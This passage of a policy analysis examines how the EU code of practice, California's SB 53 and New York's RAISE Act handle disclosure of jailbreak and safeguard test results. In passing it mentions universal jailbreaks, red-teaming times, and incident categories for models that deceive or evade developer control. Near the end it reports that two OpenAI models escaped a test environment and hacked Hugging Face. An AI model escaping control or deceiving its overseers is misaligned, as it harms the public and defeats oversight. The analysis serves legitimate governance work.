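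The Code's Safety and Security chapter does not specify who judges whether publication is necessary, so in practice the signatory decides first. It also sets no deadline. A paragraph stating that the company uses filters and refusal training, that internal and external teams tested both, and that it considers the remaining risk acceptable might well satisfy the measure. That paragraph would omit attack success rates, testing hours and any mention of a universal jailbreak. CSET criticised the limited disclosure, writing that it "significantly reduces" public scrutiny of companies' practices.

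It makes sense to keep the details of particular weaknesses secret, because they would help attackers. The case for keeping overall results secret is much weaker, because attackers gain little from learning that expert testers needed seven hours to defeat a system if they do not learn how the testers did it.

Developers do not have to publish a summary for a "similarly safe or safer model". This exemption spares them from repeating the whole process for a model that adds no material risk. They compare the new model with a "safe reference model" that they know well. The reference can be a model that has passed the full assessment and whose Model Report the AI Office has received. It can also be a model that was on the market before the code's publication, unless there are reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

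To qualify, the new model must not raise any materially different risk scenario. It must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from small increases that don't materially add to the risk. The developer must also know of no difference between the two models, including in their safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

A developer that meets these conditions for all the relevant risks doesn't have to publish a summary, hire outside evaluators before release, give outsiders access afterwards or update the Model Report every six months. It must still send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the comparison.

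The companies' newest flagship models will rarely qualify for the exemption, since they usually score higher than their predecessors. Smaller and cheaper versions are more likely to qualify. But benchmarks measure a model's capabilities, so a model could have similar scores to the reference model and still have safeguards that are easier to break. The condition about known differences addresses this only if the developer has tested well enough to find them. The reference model can also date from before July 2025, so its own safeguards may never have been tested to the code's standard.

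The public may learn more from independent researchers than from the summaries. Once a model is released, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators. They may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test the model or publish what they find, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not misusing users' data or creating a significant risk to public safety. A signatory can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

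This is close to the "safe harbor" that researchers asked for in 2024, though it protects only evaluators the company has selected. It gives them a way to publish the results of jailbreak tests without the developer's consent. They choose their own methods, so their findings may not be comparable with one another or with the company's.

### How far the form of the results is left open

Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm for every systemic risk. Under Measure 3.4, the estimate can be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, and its format can be a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate one. The code's examples range from a single word, such as "moderate" or "critical", to a matrix that combines a percentage range with a range of damage in euros.

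Developers presumably have the same freedom when they compare risk with and without safeguards. One company could report that its filters reduce the yearly probability of a certain kind of attack from 2% to 0.1%, and another that its filters reduce the risk from "critical" to "moderate". Both would comply, but the AI Office could not tell from these statements whose filters were better.

This flexibility is reasonable for the overall risk, because nobody has the data to calculate the yearly probability of a biological attack that depends on a particular AI model. A rating of "moderate" is better than an invented percentage. The same reasoning doesn't apply to jailbreak tests, which produce counts and times that a developer can report directly. The code requires signatories to hand over these figures but doesn't specify which ones to produce.

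Under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office should aim for codes that include key performance indicators "as appropriate", and for signatories to report their outcomes against them. The code's drafters tried such indicators but dropped them before the final version. They also provided no standard form for the Model Report. The European Commission's official page for the code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, offers a form for documenting models under the separate transparency chapter, but no such form for the safety and security chapter.

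Lawyers who advise developers noticed the code's lack of detail. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* (2025) observed that the final text had less detail on risk frameworks than the drafts and relied more on general principles. The firm suggested that the Commission might be hoping for a "market-led consensus" on what the frameworks should contain, and complained of a lack of clarity in the meantime. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* called the code's obligations extensive but found that its unanswered questions give providers some leeway in how they meet them. A market-led consensus might eventually produce common tests, and the code encourages companies to share evaluation methods, but a company has little reason to agree to a test on which its safeguards do badly.

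The code is more precise about protecting a model's weights from theft. Each signatory must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to keep out, and these must include "non-state external threats". The glossary defines such an attacker as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to EUR 1 million and major existing cyberattack infrastructure, but no prior access to the company. An appendix lists specific protections, such as multi-factor authentication. A signatory that departs from the list must use an alternative that achieves the same objective and justify it in the Model Report.

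The code does not define a comparable attacker for jailbreaks. It requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust" and testers to match the misusers described in the company's own scenarios. An equivalent rule might have required safeguards to withstand ten experienced red-teamers with several months and EUR 1 million. Results would still not have been fully comparable, because developers could have scored them differently, but readers would have known what kind of attack a "robust" safeguard had withstood.

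Samwald and colleagues do not explain the difference. One plausible reason is that an attacker's budget is a better measure of the threat from thieves than from jailbreakers. Thieves have to break into a particular company's network, whereas one skilled person can find a jailbreak and pass it on to thousands of people who could not have found it themselves. Another is that a similar requirement for jailbreaks would have been too hard to meet. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute needed only a little over seven hours to break the stronger of the two systems they compared. Ten professionals working for several months would have hundreds of times as long, and probably no model on sale in 2025 would have withstood them.

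## September 2025: what California's SB 53 requires developers to publish

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Unlike the EU code, it relies mainly on what developers publish on their own websites. The main rules, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, require two public documents: a frontier AI framework, in which a large frontier developer explains how it manages catastrophic risk in general, and a transparency report on each new model.

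### The frontier AI framework

A large frontier developer must write a framework, publish it, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. Four of them bear directly on misuse safeguards:

- applying mitigations, based on its assessment of whether a model has dangerous capabilities;
- reviewing whether the mitigations are adequate, as part of the decision to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
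- using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of the mitigations;
- incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into the framework.

The other six are capability thresholds, updates to the framework, protection of unreleased model weights, incident response, internal governance, and risks from the company's own use of its models.

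The word "approaches" means that the developer must describe what it does about each subject, but the law does not set what it must do. Under the third item, a company could describe its approach by writing that an outside firm attacks its biology filters for two weeks before every release, or by writing that it consults outside testers when it considers them useful. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators shortly before the final votes, confirms that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and mitigate catastrophic risks.

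Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that opposes using SB 53 as the template for a federal law, argues that a company could state in its framework that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant. This may be slightly too strong, because the act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a document without any protocols might not qualify. But the definition sets no minimum quality, so weak protocols would probably be enough.

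The item on standards is the most obvious way for a common metric to enter the frameworks. If a standards body published a jailbreak test, every large developer would have to describe how it approaches incorporating that test, though a developer could still explain that it prefers its own.

Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. ARI correctly objects that a company can drop a commitment simply by publishing an updated policy, and the law sets no standard for the justification. Outsiders can at least compare the two versions to see what the company dropped.

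### The transparency report

The first of the report's two tiers applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, and requires seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions or conditions on its use. Only the last has much to do with misuse. A developer could satisfy it by stating that its terms of service prohibit weapons development, although such a rule does not itself stop anyone from using the model that way.

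A large frontier developer must add summaries of:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved;
- the other steps it took to fulfil the framework's requirements for this model.

The Future of Privacy Forum wrote that all frontier developers must publish the risk summaries, but the statute limits them to large ones.

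The developer must publish the report before or when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A model that only the company's own staff use therefore needs no report.

Under SB 53's rule on modified models, a developer could weaken its safeguards without publishing a new report. Each large developer explains in its framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need one. Filters are usually separate programs from the model, so a company that loosened its biology filter three months after release might conclude that it had not modified the model, and leave up a report that no longer described the system customers were using.

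### How safeguard test results can become reportable

None of these clauses mentions the results of safeguard tests. The second summary comes closest, but it covers the results of assessments "of catastrophic risks". In the list for the framework, the legislature separated the potential for catastrophic risks from the effectiveness of mitigations as things for third parties to assess, but it named only the first in the clause on transparency reports. It could also have drawn on the stricter SB 1047, which would have required developers to record their tests and results in detail. The Future of Privacy Forum counts testing disclosure among the requirements that legislators removed on the way to SB 53.

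The Assembly Committee's analysis describes a broader duty. According to its summary, large developers must report their mitigation steps and "evaluations of their effectiveness" as outlined in their frameworks. The statute does not contain those words. California's attorney general could cite the analysis as evidence of what legislators intended, but would still need a clause in the statute that could be read that way.

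SB 53 does not itself require jailbreak tests, but a developer's own framework can create a duty to run them and report on them. Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside experts will spend 100 hours trying to jailbreak any model that could help make a biological weapon, and that it will count the outcome in its risk assessment. The test is then part of an assessment under the framework, and the company must publish a summary of the result. If the company promises the same test but keeps it separate from the risk assessment, the test is more likely to count as one of the "other steps". The company would then have to report that it ran the test, but it is doubtful whether it would have to report the outcome. If the company promises only "appropriate mitigations", it does not have to run a jailbreak test or report one.

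The law could also be read more broadly, as requiring developers to mention safeguards when they summarise their risk assessments. It defines catastrophic risk partly by what the developer's deployment of a model could contribute to, and companies deploy their models with filters and other safeguards. A company that considers its model safe because of a filter could hardly summarise its assessment honestly without mentioning the filter. Even on this reading, one sentence might be enough, for example that testing had confirmed that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Such a summary would not include a success rate, the hours of testing or the number of jailbreaks found.

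This arrangement gives companies a reason to promise less, because the more precisely a company describes its tests in its framework, the more it has to report and the more ways it can break the law. Companies may still write detailed frameworks to win over customers or prevent stricter legislation. But *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 (Ziosi et al., 2026), listed how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices still facing California more than a year after the law was signed.

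### System cards and best practice

One of the two clauses on the report's form lets a developer comply by publishing the required information in a larger document, "including a system card or model card", so that companies don't have to write the same thing twice. The document must include the required summaries, but the company can otherwise keep its own format. The Assembly Committee noted that these cards vary widely in detail between developers, which can create the false impression that some models are safer than others, and the law does not fix this.

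Under the other clause, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. A large developer could lawfully omit how long experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, even if every other large developer published that figure. The EU code is stricter about methods, since several of its duties require signatories to go beyond best practice.

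Both clauses fit poorly with the legislature's stated reasons for the law. It found that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary because some developers' voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* also describes the frameworks as standardized, which is true of their topics. Every large developer must cover the same ten, which makes companies' commitments easier to compare, but SB 53 doesn't prescribe a test, unit or template for the results.

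### Which safeguards the definition of catastrophic risk covers

The duties on risk apply only to catastrophic risk, so the definition determines which safeguards a company has to write about. The harm must reach the law's threshold for casualties or property damage, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The model must also contribute materially to the harm by doing one of three things:

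- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Safeguards against help with biological weapons clearly fall within the first category. Cybersecurity safeguards are less well covered because of the condition about human oversight. If a criminal directs an AI agent to break into hospital networks and leaves it to work alone, the attack could qualify. If the criminal uses a jailbroken model to write ransomware and then runs the attack personally, the attack probably does not qualify, however large the damage. A filter that blocks requests for ransomware may therefore play little part in a company's SB 53 disclosures, even if it is one of the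 company's most important safeguards. The EU code's category of large-scale cyberattacks has no such condition. Safeguards against fraud, harassment or political manipulation will usually fall outside SB 53.

The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in "substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. If testers get past a filter and the model only repeats a textbook, the company can therefore argue that the failure created no catastrophic risk. That argument is weaker if the model combines scattered sources and corrects the user's mistakes. The Assembly Committee similarly contrasted a search engine that points to information about deadly pathogens with a model that guides someone through making one. Two further exclusions cover lawful activity of the federal government and harm involving other software when the model did not materially contribute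 to that harm.

### Redactions and false statements

Developers may redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. SB 53 omits the right SB 1047 would have given the attorney general to ask for the full text of a developer's protocol, though the attorney general could presumably seek the text in a lawsuit.

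For safeguard tests, the redaction rules may matter less than the word "summaries". A company must justify blacking out the number of jailbreaks found, but it doesn't have to explain leaving that number out of its summary altogether. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed even the duty to justify redactions, arguing that it would be better not to require developers to disclose confidential information in the first place.

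SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about how they follow their frameworks. These prohibitions cover blog posts and interviews as well as the required documents. They could limit selective reporting, since a company that advertised a high refusal rate while knowing of an easily found universal jailbreak might well be misleading the public. However, the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A company that had tested its filters lightly and sincerely believed in them would have a defence, although one could argue that relying on so little testing was unreasonable.

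### What the state receives in confidence

State officials receive less than the AI Office does. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. They mainly concern misuse by a company's own staff and models that circumvent oversight, so they would rarely cover the filters that customers encounter. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the public page for submitting the summaries, repeats the statutory wording and gives no template.

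The law firm Goodwin has advised that developers may redact these summaries too. SB 53's text doesn't clearly support this, since the redaction clause applies when a developer "publishes" documents, and a confidential submission is not a publication.

All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. There are four kinds of incident:

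- tampering with or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A jailbreak is not an incident in itself, even if it defeats every safeguard on a model. The public can also report incidents, and from 2027 Cal OES must send the legislature and governor a yearly anonymised, aggregated summary of them. Cal OES may accept compliance with equivalent federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own.

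Employees may also reveal weak safeguards. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority that their company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. Late amendments removed protection for contractors. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out, this excludes outside red-teamers and auditors, who may know best how easily a filter fails.

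### Penalties and the yearly review

A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it:

- fails to publish or submit a compliant document;
- makes a prohibited false statement;
- fails to report an incident;
- breaks its own framework.

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. A large developer has annual revenue of more than $500 million, so one maximum fine under the final law is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers also have disclosure duties, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

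SB 53 penalizes developers for breaking their own frameworks, which turns a company's voluntary promises into legal duties. If a company promises 100 hours of outside red-teaming and stops after ten, the attorney general can sue even if the model harms nobody. Violations are hard to detect, though, because SB 53 doesn't assign any official to routinely check whether developers follow their frameworks. ARI expects enforcement to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions, so it expects only fairly egregious cases to be caught.

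By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine whom SB 53 covers. The department invited public comments on these terms until 1 June 2026 on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The legislature would have to adopt any changes, because late amendments removed the attorney general's power to adjust the scope by regulation. This yearly review does not extend to the contents of frameworks or transparency reports, and SB 53 gives no agency the power to prescribe a format for them.

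### The dispute over the light approach

ARI's paper identifies four omissions in SB 53: verification, standards, a way for an agency to update the rules, and emergency powers. It points out that the law does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already on sale. The company may have put such a duty in its own framework. ARI's objection about updating applies mainly to a federal version, since ARI accepts that California's legislature can amend its laws fairly easily. The objections about verification and standards also apply to the state law.

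Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* compares SB 53 with ten principles for governing AI and finds that it aligns at most partially with any of them. It correctly notes that red-teaming is "not mandated" and guardrail testing "not specified". Its broader conclusion, that SB 53 provides merely "disclosure of intentions", is less fair, because large developers must also publish summaries of completed risk assessments, including the results, and can be fined for departing from their stated intentions. SB 53 was also bound to score badly because it was designed for disclosure, while the principles call for audits and bans on releasing unsafe models.

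Supporters defended the light approach as deliberate. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "light-touch", and by September, after further cuts, "very light-touch". Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, linked it to the "trust, but verify" approach of the governor's working group in a press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025). Anthropic supported the bill and praised it for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. It argued that without a legal duty, competition could push companies to cut back their existing safety and disclosure programmes. This is a good argument for a legal minimum, even a low one. Anthropic also had little to lose, as it was already publishing a framework and system cards.

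SB 53's lack of detail has practical advantages, since legislators can't easily replace outdated jailbreak tests every few months. Ziosi and colleagues argue that disclosure can produce the evidence that later policies need. The approach has also proved easy to copy. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, with bills in several other states. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* suggests that SB 53, despite its flaws, could help states avoid conflicting definitions.

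The law as passed nevertheless requires less verification than "trust but verify" suggests. The working group had called for independent verification of companies' claims, and an earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed the audits to address opponents' concerns. Without them, readers of a transparency report have to take the company's summary of its own safeguards largely on trust. Policymakers may also find it hard to use the evidence SB 53 produces if every company measures something different.

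### Proposals for change in 2026

The law's narrow scope became a political issue in the summer of 2026. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The state said that this did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI then asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). That change would close a gap in incident prevention and reporting, but it would not require companies to publish more about how well their misuse safeguards work.

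In September, Newsom signed two laws on outside verification. SB 813 sets up certification for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Neither requires developers to undergo an audit, and in mid-November SB 53 was still the only California law with safety duties for frontier developers, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on 18 September, described SB 53 as setting "baseline requirements" for deploying safe AI. SB 53 does not itself prohibit a company from releasing a model whose safeguards have failed every test.

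On 18 November the governor's office recommended that the state go further than SB 53 by setting baseline standards for all AI companies and requiring independent safety testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Until these proposals become law, each developer still chooses which safeguard tests to run and how to summarise them.

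## June 2025 to November 2026: how New York's RAISE Act changed and what it now requires

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The bill was closer to California's vetoed SB 1047 than to SB 53, because it would have required developers to have adequate safeguards as well as describe them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to rewrite it to follow SB 53 more closely. The rewritten act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

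### The bill of June 2025

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or S6953-B, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Before releasing a model, they would have had to implement "appropriate safeguards" to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. A separate clause would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm.

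The bill did not define "appropriate" or "unreasonable", but its rule on harm inflicted by other people gave some guidance. Such harm counted against the developer only if three conditions held:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm;
- the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of those activities;
- a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

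If a terrorist had used a jailbroken model to make a pathogen, a court might therefore have had to decide whether a better filter would have stopped the attack. Comparable figures on other developers' filters would have been useful evidence.

Developers would also have had to publish a safety and security protocol, with redactions to protect, for example, trade secrets and public safety. It would have had to describe "in detail" how they tested whether a model posed an unreasonable risk and whether people could misuse or modify it in ways that increased the risk. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could have requested the full text, with only the redactions federal law required.

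The bill's strictest documentation rule would have required developers to record the specific tests they used and the results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. To repeat a jailbreak test, for example, another team would need to know how the experts wrote their prompts, which version of the model they attacked, which filters were on and what counted as a success. A note that experts attacked the biology filter for 40 hours and got past it once would not have been enough.

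This rule closely followed SB 1047, which also required developers to make the records only "as and when reasonably possible". But New York's bill expressly made misuse part of the testing procedure, and a developer could hardly judge whether people could misuse its model without trying to break its safeguards.

The bill did not require developers to publish the test records or send them to anyone. The records would probably have been useful mainly after something went wrong. The attorney general could have sought them in a lawsuit, and an expert could have rerun the tests to check the developer's account.

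The bill that the legislature passed contains no audit duty, although some law firms said it did. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) and Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* both listed an annual audit by an independent third party. Kilpatrick cites the bill as A6453-A, but the legislature passed A6453-B, so the firm may have summarised an earlier draft.

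### The governor's conditions

New York governors can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature then amends it, through what are called chapter amendments. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) explains that Hochul did this with the RAISE Act. She opened the negotiations with a proposal almost identical to SB 53, according to the New York politics magazine City & State (2025). Legislators accepted the Californian text as the base and obtained a few changes to strengthen it.

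Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 but objected in the accompanying memo that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She also announced in the memo an agreement to add requirements for developers to publish frameworks with "standardized criteria to promote transparency".

The objection was reasonable, since a developer reading the June bill could not have known which safeguards were "appropriate". Legislators removed the duty, though they could instead have specified what a safeguard must withstand or how to test it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the amendments addressed Hochul's concerns by aligning the act with California's law, but that law is no more specific about how strong a safeguard must be.

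Hochul signed the replacement, S8828, on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### What the replacement removed

S8828, published by the New York State Senate (2026), repeals the earlier text of the act and substitutes a new one. Most of the new text, including the definition of catastrophic risk, matches SB 53. These are the changes that matter most for misuse safeguards:

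| Subject | Bill passed in June 2025 | Replacement signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of safeguards | "Appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk | No minimum; the developer must follow its own framework |
| Release of dangerous models | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | No prohibition |
| Testing procedure | Published in detail | No separate duty; the framework covers risk assessment |
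| Test records | Detailed enough for others to replicate the tests | No duty |
| Test results | Kept by the developer | Published summary of the results of risk assessments |
| Unredacted protocol or framework | Available to state officials on request | No right of access |
| Failure of safeguards | Reportable in some cases without actual harm | Not an incident in itself |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

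The most important change is the loss of the requirement to keep test records. Under S8828, a developer can state publicly that tests confirmed its safeguards were adequate without keeping the data behind that statement. It must keep any information it redacts from a published document for five years, but this doesn't cover details that were never in the document. If the attorney general later suspects that the statement was misleading, little evidence may remain to check it against. Most companies will presumably keep some records for their own use, and signatories of the EU code must keep theirs for at least ten years, so the gap is most serious for developers that have not signed the code.

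Under the June bill, the public would have learned how a developer tested its models but not what it found. The rewrite, S8828, improves on this by adopting California's transparency report, which must summarise the results of risk assessments. As in California, it is uncertain how far that summary must cover tests of safeguards.

The change to incident reporting affects safeguards more directly than the change to penalties, though it has received less attention. The June bill's list of safety incidents included "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" and unauthorised use of a model. Developers would have had to report such an event within 72 hours if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak that produced usable instructions for a biological weapon could plausibly have met that test, even if nobody had acted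 on the instructions. S8828 keeps the 72-hour deadline but adopts California's four kinds of incident, so the state may never learn of a jailbreak unless it leads to serious harm.

The rule on false statements changed too. The June bill prohibited developers from knowingly making materially misleading omissions in the required documents. That could have applied to a company that published a high refusal rate but left out a known universal jailbreak. S8828 mentions only false or misleading statements, so the attorney general would have to argue that leaving out the jailbreak made the refusal rate misleading, and a court might agree. The new rule is stricter in one respect, because the attorney general no longer has to prove that the developer knew the statement was false. However, S8828 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

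The act also no longer covers some smaller models. The June bill covered models produced by distillation, in which a large model's output is used to train a smaller one. It applied if the computing power for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. S8828 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A distilled model may have its own safeguards, which may be weaker than the original's, but its developer will usually not have to report on them in New York.

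### Where New York's wording differs from California's

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require frameworks that cover the same ten subjects and transparency reports that are almost identical. But SB 53 requires the framework to describe how a developer "approaches" each subject, whereas the RAISE Act requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' required frameworks and reports as identical despite these differences. In the press release *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the act, counts the requirement of detail among its improvements on California's law.

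One of the ten subjects is the use of third parties to assess whether mitigations work. A company that writes only that it consults outside testers when useful might satisfy California's law, but New York's would probably require it to explain when it hires them, what access they get and what it does with their findings. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", so a vague framework could be a violation in itself.

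California's law gives developers an incentive to promise little, which New York's requirement also weakens. A developer in New York can still choose a weak test, but it has less freedom to describe the test vaguely. If companies write one framework for both states, as they probably will, readers elsewhere will also benefit from New York's wording.

However, the act does not define "in detail", and the phrase applies only to the framework. The transparency report, where the results appear, still has to include only "summaries". A company could therefore give New York a precise account of how it tests its filters but only one sentence on the results.

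New York also left out California's sentence that developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practice in their disclosures. The omission does not make best practice compulsory, but it means developers in New York cannot cite the sentence, as they can in California, to argue that legislators wanted such disclosures to remain voluntary.

The RAISE Act has no equivalent of SB 53's protection for employees who blow the whistle, although other state laws may protect them. The New York attorney general's office runs a portal for whistleblowers in the technology industry, and reminded workers of it in September 2026.

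### "Standardized" disclosures without a standard form

One of S8828's opening legislative findings, nearly identical to one in SB 53, is that "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" are necessary. But neither bill prescribes a format for the results of safeguard tests.

Of S8828's provisions, the ten subjects come closest to the "standardized criteria" in Hochul's memo. As in California, they standardise the topics but not the results, and a developer can still include its transparency report in a system card it designs itself.

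Legislators did standardise other documents. An incident report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a short description, and whether the incident was connected with the company's internal use of the model. Large developers must also file a registration statement on a form that the state prescribes. A similar form for jailbreak tests would have needed regular revision, but it could at least have required developers to state whether the filters were on, how long the testers worked and whether they found a universal jailbreak.

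### The power to add requirements

The RAISE Act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. This is the act's most important difference from SB 53 for establishing a common metric, because no California agency can add to what developers must publish about their safeguards.

Section 1429 authorises the office to adopt rules to implement the act "as needed". The office also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that these would facilitate safety and transparency in line with the act's purpose. The section's examples of such requirements include plans for sharing information after a critical safety incident and a duty to send frameworks to the office. Results of safeguard tests are not among the examples, but the list is expressly not exhaustive.

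The office might want every transparency report to state how many hours outside experts needed to find a universal jailbreak. It could argue that the figure makes safeguards more transparent and that the legislature called for standardised disclosures. The office's permission to "consider" a requirement seems to include permission to impose one, because the sentence granting it is in a section titled "Rulemaking authority" and would have little purpose otherwise, though a developer could argue for the narrower reading.

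It is less clear whether the office could make developers run a particular test. Section 1429 mentions reporting and publishing information but does not mention producing it. A developer that had never measured how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak could argue that it had nothing to report. The office might avoid this problem by requiring each developer to give the figure or state that it had not measured it. The results might not be comparable, but customers and researchers would know which companies had not run the test.

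The office would also have to decide who sees the results. The act exempts incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks from the state's freedom of information law, but not test results that developers might send under a new rule. Before asking for details of working jailbreaks, the office would need to consider whether existing exemptions, such as those for trade secrets, were enough to protect them.

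The registration statement, under section 1428, is another possible route. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing one and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement must include:

- the company's identity and the names it does business under;
- the addresses of its principal place of business and its offices in New York;
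- its major owners, meaning those with at least 5% of a privately held company or 50% of a publicly traded one;
- three contacts who can answer the state's questions.

None of the listed items concerns safeguards, so a company could complete them without having tested any filters. The statement must also contain "all the information required by the office", and the office could perhaps use this clause to ask for a link to the company's latest safeguard tests, or for a few standard figures. But registration would be a poor substitute for a rule on transparency reports. Companies renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership or other reported information changes, and they release models much more often than that. The act only requires the office to publish a list of the developers that have filed, so the public might not see the answers. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000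 a day, which is negligible for companies of this size.

From 2028, the office must also report every year to the governor and legislative leaders. The report will include anonymised information on incidents. It can also cover anything else the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the act. The office could use the report to compare what developers disclose about their safeguards and identify gaps, without first making a rule.

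### The new office, the research centre and the enforcement unit

The office is called DIGIT, short for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. On 21 September 2026, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, the technology lawyer Marc Gilman, as deputy director (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman previously led compliance at an AI security company. DIGIT was still at an early stage of hiring little more than three months before the act takes effect, and it would need technical staff to write a sound rule on jailbreak tests.

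DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. Large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

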